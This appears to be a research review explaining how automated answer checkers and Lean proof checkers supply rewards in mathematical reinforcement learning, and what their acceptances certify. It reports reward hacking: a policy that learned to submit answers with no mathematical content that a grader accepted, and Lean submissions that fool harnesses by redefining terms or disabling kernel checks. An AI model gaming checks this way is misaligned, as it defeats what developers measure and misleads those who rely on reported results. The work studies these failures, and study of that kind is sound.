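# What automated answer checkers actually certify in mathematical reinforcement learning

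## How a checker's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it write several responses to a problem. An automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and the training makes the accepted responses more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a machine can test a response without a person reading it. The checker may be a short program that compares the final answer with a stored one, a second language model, or software that verifies formal proofs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the method now underlies most openly published reasoning models. They attribute its appeal to low cost, the absence of human labeling, and a widespread belief that such rewards are hard to game.

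A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a set of probabilities, so it will usually write different responses if given the same problem twice. Researchers call a model in training the policy, meaning a source of responses that each have some probability. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters.

### From verdict to update

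Suppose the problem is to find the probability that the sum of two fair dice is a multiple of 3. Of the 36 equally likely outcomes, 12 qualify, so the answer is 1/3. The policy writes eight responses, of which two end in 1/3 and six end in something else. The checker gives the two correct responses a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The training algorithm converts these rewards into signed numbers, called advantages, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then writes responses to new problems, and the process repeats. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

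The conversion rule in that work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the same company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the checker accepts two of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.

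The advantage therefore depends on how the rest of the group did. If the checker accepts one response in eight, that response gets +2.65. If it accepts seven, each of them gets +0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the formula, since dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. Some later variants omit the division. When the checker accepts all eight responses or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

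The algorithm limits how far a single update can move the policy in two ways, neither of which depends on whether the mathematics is right. It computes the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and stops giving credit once that ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1. It also subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of the model.

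In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* does this because the reward comes only at the end and does not indicate which step earned it. Suppose one of the two accepted responses lists the 12 favorable outcomes and divides by 36. The other argues that a sum leaves one of three remainders when divided by 3, so each remainder must have probability 1/3. That inference is invalid, because three possibilities need not be equally likely. The same reasoning would give 1/5 for the probability that the sum is a multiple of 5, but the true value is 7/36. Both responses get +1.73 because both final answers are correct, and the update makes the faulty sentence more likely along with the rest of its response. A bare guess of 1/3 would have received the same advantage.

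### Three kinds of checker

An answer checker is a rule-based program. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides a checker's work into extraction, normalization and comparison, and the programmer makes choices in each. For example, a response to the dice problem might end with the line "The probability is `\boxed{ \frac{12}{36} }.`" The box is a typesetting command that models learn to put around a final answer. The stored answer, called the reference answer, is 1/3.

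- Extraction: the program searches for the box and copies what is inside, ignoring everything before it.
- Normalization: it removes the spaces and rewrites the typeset fraction as 12/36.
- Equality test: it compares 12/36 with 1/3.

The result of the last step depends on the test. 12/36 and 1/3 differ as strings, so a string comparison gives the response 0. They are equal as decimal numbers and when a computer algebra system simplifies both expressions, so either of these tests would give 1. Many checkers try several tests in turn, and the order and settings can affect the result. Xin examined one checker whose numeric test tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, and it accepted 10,001 where the reference answer was 10,000. Some checkers accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a period after it.

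In a published reward function from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the test can easily change without anyone deciding to change it. The function takes the model's answer from between two tags and the reference answer from the box in the stored solution. If the user has installed a particular add-on package, the function compares the two answers as mathematical expressions. Otherwise, it strips the surrounding spaces and compares the characters.

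A model grader is a language model used as the checker. It reads the final answer or the whole response, usually alongside the reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can match "one in three" to 1/3, which many answer checkers can't do, and it can in principle reject the argument about remainders. Developers can also have a trained model score each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* tried this and got better results than with a single score per response. The drawback is that the verdict comes from a second trained model, which makes errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which model graders approved a response that contained only a colon.

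The remaining kind, the proof checker, works on mathematics written in a formal language. The most common one in this field is Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are both pieces of code. Here is the fact that two even numbers have an even sum:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
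```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for natural numbers a, b, m and n, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice (m + n). The proof follows `:=`. It replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, then multiplies out the bracket on the right, which makes both sides of the equation identical.

Lean expands this one-line proof into a complete record of elementary inferences. The kernel, a small core program, accepts the record only if every inference follows from fixed rules and the last one yields the statement. If the author deletes `Nat.mul_add`, the two sides no longer match and Lean reports an error. If the author changes the claim to a + b = 2 × (m × n), which is false for m = n = 1, a correctly working kernel will not accept any proof of it. For training, software around the kernel (the harness) compiles what the policy wrote and converts the outcome into a reward of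 1 or 0.

Proof checkers can handle problems that answer checkers cannot. *DeepSeek-R1* used 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and it excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Lean can determine whether a proof is correct once the problem is written in Lean's language. But as Gupta and Joshi stress, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

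### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is a response that the checker accepts but the designer wanted rejected, and a false negative is the reverse. Both depend on what the designer wanted, so the same verdict can be correct for one purpose and an error for another, as Gupta and Joshi make explicit. Most studies take a correct final answer as the aim, but if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

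The dice problem shows the difference. Suppose the checker compares characters only:

| Response | Verdict | If the aim is a correct answer | If the aim is a valid derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 12 of 36 outcomes, answers 1/3 | accept | right verdict | right verdict |
| Argues from three remainders, answers 1/3 | accept | right verdict | false positive |
| Counts 12 of 36 outcomes, answers 12/36 | reject | false negative | false negative |
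| Guesses 1/2 | reject | right verdict | right verdict |

A checker's error rate also depends on whether the standard is a correct answer or a valid derivation. In the group of eight responses, the checker accepted none of the six wrong answers, so its false-positive rate for correct answers is zero. If only the response that counted outcomes contains a valid derivation, the checker accepted one of the seven responses without one, so the same verdicts give a false-positive rate of one in seven for valid derivations. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the researchers applied.

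Errors can also come from the stored answer. If someone had typed 7/36 into the answer key by mistake, a flawless comparison program would reject every correct response to the dice problem and accept any that ended in 7/36.

False positives matter more in training when the policy can learn to produce them. The policy can learn little from a few scattered typing errors in an answer key, but it can readily exploit a grader that approves any response opening with a certain phrase. Whenever the policy writes the phrase, the reward is 1, and if other responses in the group failed, the advantage is positive and the phrase becomes more frequent. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining reward in a way that defeats what the designer set out to measure. It requires no intention, since the update strengthens whatever preceded a reward. Gupta and Joshi draw the general point from a theoretical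 result that GRPO, under idealized assumptions, raises the success rate above that of the starting model. The proof works for any reward of 1 or 0, so "success" here means only that the grader accepted the response.

### Where the method came from

RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO in February 2024, still used a trained reward model. Rules that judged answers as right or wrong supplied that model's training data, but the policy received its score from the reward model. GRPO changed how expected reward was estimated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of the time, needed an additional large network for this, and GRPO used the group's average reward instead.

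*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. It replaced the reward model in this stage with a verification function. For grade-school word problems, the function compared the last number in the response with the label and gave 10 points for a match and zero otherwise. The training algorithm was PPO. *Tulu 3* credited earlier work with having used verification in this way for mathematics alone. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* combined the rule-based reward with GRPO at large scale. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses before reinforcement learning, although the starting model's original training text already contained a large amount of written-out reasoning. The reward covered only the final answer and the layout of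 the response, not the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The same paper gives the usual reason for trusting rules over learned judges. DeepSeek's researchers had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, so they did not use them for reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite stronger claims by others. They quote one study that calls exact matching of answers "unhackable" and describe a survey that presents RLVR as nearly eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

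This argument has some merit. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, so it will badly overrate some texts, and a policy that trains against it for thousands of steps has many chances to find them. A comparison with a stored answer leaves far less room for this, since the response has to contain that answer in the right place and in a form the program recognizes. But the argument applies only to the last line of the response. The comparison doesn't protect against the remainder shortcut, which passes by producing exactly what the checker requires. *Tulu 3* itself reported a milder problem. Average scores across its full set of tests typically fell when the penalty on drifting from the starting model was loosened.

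This kind of training leaves open what a policy learns. It might learn to produce answers because they are true, in which case it would not simply follow the checker on a problem where the stored answer was wrong. Or it might learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. On problems where the checker accepts every true answer and no others, both policies would receive the same rewards, so the training would not favor either one.

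## What an accepted answer and an accepted proof each imply

An acceptance shows only that a program ran a test and got a certain result. Concluding that an answer is true or that a theorem holds requires further premises, which differ between answer checkers and proof checkers. What an acceptance establishes also determines whether we can distinguish a policy that produces correct outputs from one that produces whatever the checker accepts.

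### From a matched string to a true answer

When an answer checker accepts a response, the program has judged the string it extracted to be equal to the reference answer. Three premises are enough to get from there to "the answer is true":

- Extraction: the string is the response's answer to the question asked.
- Equality: whenever the test reports a match, the two expressions have the same value.
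- Reference: the stored answer is the true answer to the problem as worded.

A value copied accurately from a correct proof may not answer the question. *RePro* (2026), a method for rewriting test problems, takes its final answers from formally verified proofs. Suppose the task is to find the sum of two unknowns, and the proof establishes that one is 3, the other is 4 and their sum is 7. All three values are correct, but only 7 is the answer. *RePro* therefore copies a value without doing any arithmetic on it, then separately checks whether it answers the question.

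An accepted answer can differ from the correct one even when the test is very strict. HorizonMath, a set of unsolved problems, accepts a proposed formula if it agrees with a numerical reference value to high precision. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that passing such a check is evidence rather than proof. Different quantities can agree to many digits. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth.

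We can conclude that a rejected answer is wrong only if the test recognizes every correct form of the answer. The character comparison in the dice problem rejected 12/36, which was a correct form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls final-answer comparison "simple but brittle" for this reason.

Even with perfect extraction, a perfect equality test and a perfect answer key, an accepted answer would not certify the reasoning, because none of these premises concerns the reasoning. Inferring a valid derivation from an accepted answer requires assuming that this policy rarely gets such a problem right through bad reasoning. That assumption is more plausible when the answer is a twelve-digit number than when it is yes or no, but the policy might still have memorized the number or extended a pattern from small cases without proving that it continues.

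Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, calling final-answer rewards an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. They instead use a model grader that reads a whole proof and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. They first trained this grader by rewarding it for matching human experts' scores. This reward had a similar flaw, because the grader could earn it in full by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing errors that the proof did not contain. They then trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

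Because such a grader reads the derivation, its verdict can be evidence about the reasoning, but only as good as the grader itself.

### How much a right answer says about the reasoning

A right answer still makes a valid derivation more likely, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are validly derived and right, 10% are flawed but right, and 60% are wrong. An answer checker that makes no mistakes about answers accepts the first two groups, which make up 40% of all responses. The probability that an accepted response is validly derived is

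0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

Of every hundred responses, 30 have a valid derivation, and all of them pass. Ten of the other 70 also pass, so a quarter of the accepted responses are flawed. Acceptance still raises the probability of a valid derivation from 30% to 75%, which multiplies the odds by seven.

Suppose the checker in this example also accepted one wrong answer in twenty. It would then accept 43% of responses, of which about 93% would have right answers and 70% would have valid derivations. Fixing the checker would raise the share of right answers to 100%, but it would raise the share of valid derivations only to 75%, the most that better answer checking can achieve here.

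The share of accepted responses that have a valid derivation also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If the question is yes or no, and the 70% of responses without a valid derivation are right half the time, the checker accepts 65% of all responses. Only 46% of the accepted responses have a valid derivation.

The real proportions vary with the model and the problems, and researchers have to examine the reasoning itself to estimate them.

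### From a checked proof to a true theorem

When a proof checker accepts a submission, the literal result is that this kernel accepted a proof of this formal statement from these axioms. Four premises lead from there to "the informal theorem is true":

- Faithful statement: the formal statement means the same as the informal problem.
- Acceptable axioms: the assumptions behind the proof are ones that the reader is willing to grant.
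- Sound kernel: the kernel accepts only what follows from the rules of its logic.
- Secure harness: a submission cannot get a passing verdict without going through the kernel's check.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the kernel as a trust boundary. They divide formal testing into five steps: someone states a problem in ordinary language, someone translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and the harness reports a score. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty. That certainty does not cover the reported score, the translation, or the original problem, which may be false or ambiguous.

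The dice problem shows how the translation can go wrong. Suppose someone formalizes the claim about how many of the 36 outcomes have a sum divisible by 5, and writes each die as a number in Lean's `range 6`, which runs from 0 to 5. Lean can then prove that the count is 8. The proof is correct for dice numbered 0 to 5, but for ordinary dice the count is 7. The kernel has no access to the informal problem, so it cannot detect the difference.

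Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Judging the meaning requires a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. An automatic pipeline translated 18 of them into Lean, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each translation. *Adversarial inputs*, a guide to Lean's type checking, warns that even a logically sound file can contain declarations designed to fool a human reader.

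Formal statements that misrepresent the original problem tend to be overrepresented among accepted proofs, because an accidentally weakened statement is easier to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the formal statements are accidentally trivial, and that the policy proves all of these and 20% of the rest. It then proves 24 of every 100 statements, and 5 of those, about a fifth, are trivial.

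The kernel and harness premises concern software, and both kinds of software have had real faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out increasingly strict checks according to how far the reader trusts whoever wrote the proof. For everyday work, the check marks in the editor are enough. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called Comparator, which works as follows:

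1. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submitted code can do.
3. It exports the proof and, outside the sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both.
4. It confirms that the submission proves the same statement as the trusted file.

Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs that pass Comparator, and they list the tricks it is meant to stop. A submission might prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check during compilation. The Lean Language Reference lists five assumptions that remain even with Comparator. Lean's logic must be sound, Comparator's own code must be correct, the sandbox must be secure, no single bug can affect all the checkers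 used, and the trusted statement must be right.

### Axioms, consistency and independence

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, lists three that are an important part of how people do mathematics in Lean:

- `propext` (propositional extensionality): two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound` (quotient soundness): when Lean forms a quotient, which groups related objects together, any two related objects become equal in it. Mathematicians use quotients to construct the integers and the real numbers.
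- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, Lean can pick one without saying which. This implies the law of excluded middle, that every proposition either holds or does not.

A proof may depend on other axioms too. If a user declares falsehood as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it tracks which axioms each proof depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. The list also exposes unfinished proofs, because the placeholder `sorry` works by adding an axiom that can prove anything. Comparator, as Adamczewski and Bloom use it, rejects any proof that relies on an axiom beyond the standard three.

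Mathematicians assume that these three axioms are consistent with the rest of Lean's logic, meaning that no contradiction follows. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. When Huỳnh asked in a forum discussion why nobody could prove that Lean's foundation is consistent, Mario Carneiro, who has done much of the work on Lean's theory, replied that a consistency proof always raises the question of which assumptions it relies on (Carneiro, Huỳnh and Buzzard, 2021).

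Logicians have instead proved a relative result, which compares Lean with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist (nLab, *inaccessible cardinal*). Lean can prove a contradiction if and only if, for some whole number n, ZFC can prove one with the added axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist. The argument goes back to Benjamin Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), which encoded each kind of theory in the other. Carneiro gave the version for Lean in 2019.

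The 2019 proof does not apply directly to the current version of Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro explains that Lean 4 added features that significantly change the theory, although later work by another researcher covers some of them. He also reports an error in the 2019 work's proof that each expression has essentially one type. He says the consistency result still holds because it can be proved without that step. The one-type theorem, which now lacks a proof, still matters for proving the kernel program correct, and he has verified only parts of the kernel so far.

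Relative consistency is also a limited guarantee, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, even though its new axiom is false.

Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a stronger result, that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, provided that each system represents these in its usual way. They argue that a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, should also accept that the conjecture is true. Their theorem covers a great deal of mathematics, but not statements about all functions on the real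 numbers. It also builds on Carneiro's 2019 description of Lean, so the caveat about newer features applies here too.

Even if the axioms are consistent, some statements are independent of them, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute those statements. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. In a forum exchange with Paz (2024), Carneiro notes that statements independent of ZFC, such as this one, are also independent in Lean with its three standard axioms.

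Independence could also affect ordinary-looking problems. One problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* is to find the minimum number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that it may be independent of the ZFC axioms. If a training problem were independent of Lean's axioms, a correctly working checker would reject every attempted proof and disproof, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

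A rejected proof shows only that this submission did not prove the theorem. The theorem may still be true, and refuting it requires a proof of its negation. A rejection may also reflect difficulty with Lean rather than with the mathematics. For example, a correct argument might rely on a standard result that is not yet in Lean's library, so the model would have to prove that result too.

### What a formal proof leaves open

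Unlike an accepted answer, an accepted proof certifies a derivation, but only the one written in Lean. Models often also explain their proofs in ordinary language, and the kernel does not check those explanations. A response could pair a correct formal proof with an explanation that misstates the key idea or describes a stronger theorem than the one proved, and the harness would still pass it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* includes a case in which the informal account goes further than the formal statement. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about infinite graphs (networks of points joined by edges) in which any finite part can be colored with two colors, so that joined points differ, after deleting a limited number of edges. The limit grows with the size of the part. They suspected that, however slowly it grew, some such graph would still need infinitely many colors. A pre-release version of OpenAI's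 GPT-6 Astra disproved this with a Lean proof that, for some slowly growing limit, three colors are always enough. The formal statement is only that such a limit exists. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument also appears to work for a specific limit, roughly log n / log log n for a part with n points, but the kernel did not certify that stronger claim.

They are confident that the five solutions they report are correct, but say mathematicians have not yet "digested" them. Bloom's informal summaries are placeholders until experts write full papers. While trying to understand another of the solutions, he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural.

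The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture. Choosing open problems rules out copying a complete published solution, but Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods. GPT-6 Astra disproved the coloring conjecture in all six attempts. After what they call a superficial examination, the two researchers believe that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Lean accepted all six, but people still have to judge which ones are essentially the same and what is new in them.

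The table sets out the two kinds of acceptance side by side.

| | Accepted answer | Accepted formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Literal result | The program judged the extracted string equal to the reference answer | This kernel accepted a proof of this formal statement from these axioms |
| Link to the question | The string is the response's answer to the question asked | The formal statement means the same as the informal problem |
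| Taken as given | The reference answer is true | The axioms are acceptable |
| Soundness of the test | A reported match means equal values | The kernel accepts only what follows from its rules |
| Surrounding software | The extraction code copies the right string | The harness cannot be bypassed |
| Conclusion if every premise holds | The answer is true | The informal theorem is true |
| Validity of the derivation | Does not follow from any premise about the check | Follows for the formal proof, given a sound kernel and a secure harness |
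| Meaning of a rejection | The answer is wrong, if the test also recognizes every correct form | This submission is not an accepted proof; the theorem may still be true |
| Still open | How the response reached the answer | Whether the informal explanation matches, and whether the result is new or interesting |

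## Audits of answer checkers on fixed sets of responses

To measure how often answer checkers and model graders err, researchers collect responses, run a checker on them and compare its verdicts with a judgment they trust more. That judgment is nearly always about whether the final answer is correct, not whether the derivation is valid.

Most audits report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. A checker with a recall of 0.9 therefore has a false-negative rate of 0.1. Precision alone does not give the false-positive rate, because it also depends on how many of the responses are wrong. If 95 of 100 responses are correct, a checker that accepts everything has a precision of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1.

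### How often rules reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for mathematical reinforcement learning and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to label whether each final answer matched the reference answer. To check GPT-4o's labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, some of them science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

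The researchers then ran three widely used answer checkers on the responses of one strong model. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset, so an answer that passed the rules almost always matched the reference. Recall was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
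| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The Verl checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse typeset mathematics, which accounts for much of the gap between them. But parsing still misses some equivalent answers. In one rejected response, the model gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. In another, it wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the binomial coefficient "n choose 4".

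Recall also fell as the models got better, averaging 0.92 for the two models that write long chains of reasoning, well below the figure for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to complex problems that only the stronger models solve and that rule-based checkers misjudge. If they are right, an error rate measured on one model's responses will tend to be too low for its successor. On general-science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the same three checkers had a recall of 0.35 to 0.58.

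Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejections. They had a model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a popular checker. Two language models then compared each response with the reference answer. The researchers counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models judged the answer correct. Both did so for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

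This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so false negatives were closer to 9% of all responses. If nearly every response the checker accepted was correct, its recall was about 0.9, in line with the results of Huang and colleagues.

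The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. The next most common was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. In one group of source problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

False negatives like these can remove whole problems from training, since a group of responses that all receive 0 gives the policy nothing to learn from. Early in a training run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the final score was 51.82 with the false negatives and 54.46 when Xu and colleagues corrected them.

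Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, so any rejection is certain to be an error and no human or model judge is needed. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of common checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on inputs it was meant to handle, and 74.1% of another's.

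The error rate on a model's own responses depends on how often the model writes in the affected forms, so these figures don't measure it. For example, a checker that mishandles periods doesn't affect a policy that never puts a period after its answer. The spread between configurations is still a problem when comparing published results, since two teams using the same library with different configurations can assign different rewards to the same responses.

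Xin's audit also found false positives. The checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, because an error of 1 then falls within its relative tolerance, and none when it was smaller. Its false-positive rate averaged over answers of all sizes was 16.0%, which does not show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The flaw matters most in counting problems, where answers are often large and off-by-one mistakes are common.

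### When the stored answer is wrong

None of these audits tests the reference answers. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o that it did not need to solve the problem, and Xin's rewrites start from the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, such an audit counts a checker as right when it rejects a correct answer. The two language models that Xu and colleagues used flagged three questions with wrong reference answers, but nobody was searching for such errors systematically.

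Such errors occur even in carefully prepared problem sets. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with stored answers, run by the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error can be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong reference answers may be smaller.

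Gupta and Joshi's survey includes evidence from training data. One team wanted deliberately false labels for an experiment and took them from answers that a checker had marked wrong, but 16.4% of these answers were correct. The checker had rejected them because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Gupta and Joshi also put the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

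After a formatting failure, the policy can still earn the reward by writing the true answer in another form, but if the reference answer is wrong, only the mistaken answer passes. The policy is most likely to produce that answer when the error is easy to make, such as treating unequally likely cases as equally likely, because it may then make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

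### How often model graders accept wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, report error counts for both kinds of checker on responses from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. In the examples they print, an answer is correct if it has the same value as the benchmark's answer.

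| | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| Model grader | 81 | 168 |

One of the 52 answers was 0.028672, where the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625.

Cai and colleagues also express these counts as percentages of all 500 items. False negatives were 10.4% for the rules and 16.2% for the grader, and false positives were 0% and 33.6%. False-negative and false-positive rates would instead divide by the number of correct and wrong responses. The counts set limits on those rates for the grader. It rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones, so at most 332 responses were correct and at most 419 were wrong. It therefore rejected at least 81/332, or 24%, of the correct responses and accepted at least 168/419, or 40%, of the wrong ones. Its precision was at most 60%.

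Huang and colleagues obtained much better figures when they ran ten model graders without rules, with precision ranging from 0.94 to nearly 1. The graders in the two studies may have had different information. Huang and colleagues gave theirs the reference answer and the model's extracted answer and asked whether the two were equivalent. In the training setup that Cai and colleagues describe, the grader receives the problem and the model's solution. If they obtained their 500-item counts in the same way, the grader had to work out for itself whether the solution was right, which is much harder than comparing two expressions.

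High precision over all responses can also hide poor performance on the difficult ones, because most of the responses that a grader accepts are easy cases that a rule would also have accepted. Huang and colleagues separately tested the graders on responses that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, where a grader could be most useful. On these responses, an off-the-shelf grader with 1.5 billion parameters had an average precision of 0.68, so about a third of the responses it accepted were wrong. It accepted only 49% of the correct ones. The best grader in the study, which its developers had trained for the task, had a precision of 0.90 and accepted 86% of the correct responses.

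Errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when the same model solves the problem and grades the answer. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* examines models that write both a solution and the tests that check it. Mistakes in the solution carried over into the tests, and 13.8% of the acceptances on MATH-500 were false by the paper's measure. The rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 30.8% on the hardest. Using several graders helps less than their number suggests, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

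Cai and colleagues also trained four models with a language model as the judge, and all four ended with lower average benchmark scores than they reached with a rule-based reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 29.6 with the judge and 41.1 with the rule-based reward.

### A more accurate grader that failed as a reward

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a better score on their fixed set of responses led to better training. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter grader on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict matched GPT-4o's. On the responses that rules had not accepted, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

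They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a combined checker, which applied the rules to every response and then the grader to those the rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training problems so that the researchers could compare the reward with an outside judgment.

For about 450 iterations the reward and GPT-4o's ratings stayed close together. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's ratings fell steeply, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the grader accepted. GPT-4o is also a model grader and could have been wrong, but the fall in benchmark accuracy also suggests that the policy got worse.

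The average benchmark scores at the best point of each run were:

| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Rules and the original grader | 57.3 | – |
| Rules and the fine-tuned grader | 55.6 | 55.5 |

Training with the original grader produced the better policy, even though that grader had done worse in the audit. This comparison uses the best score from each run, so it leaves out the collapse that followed.

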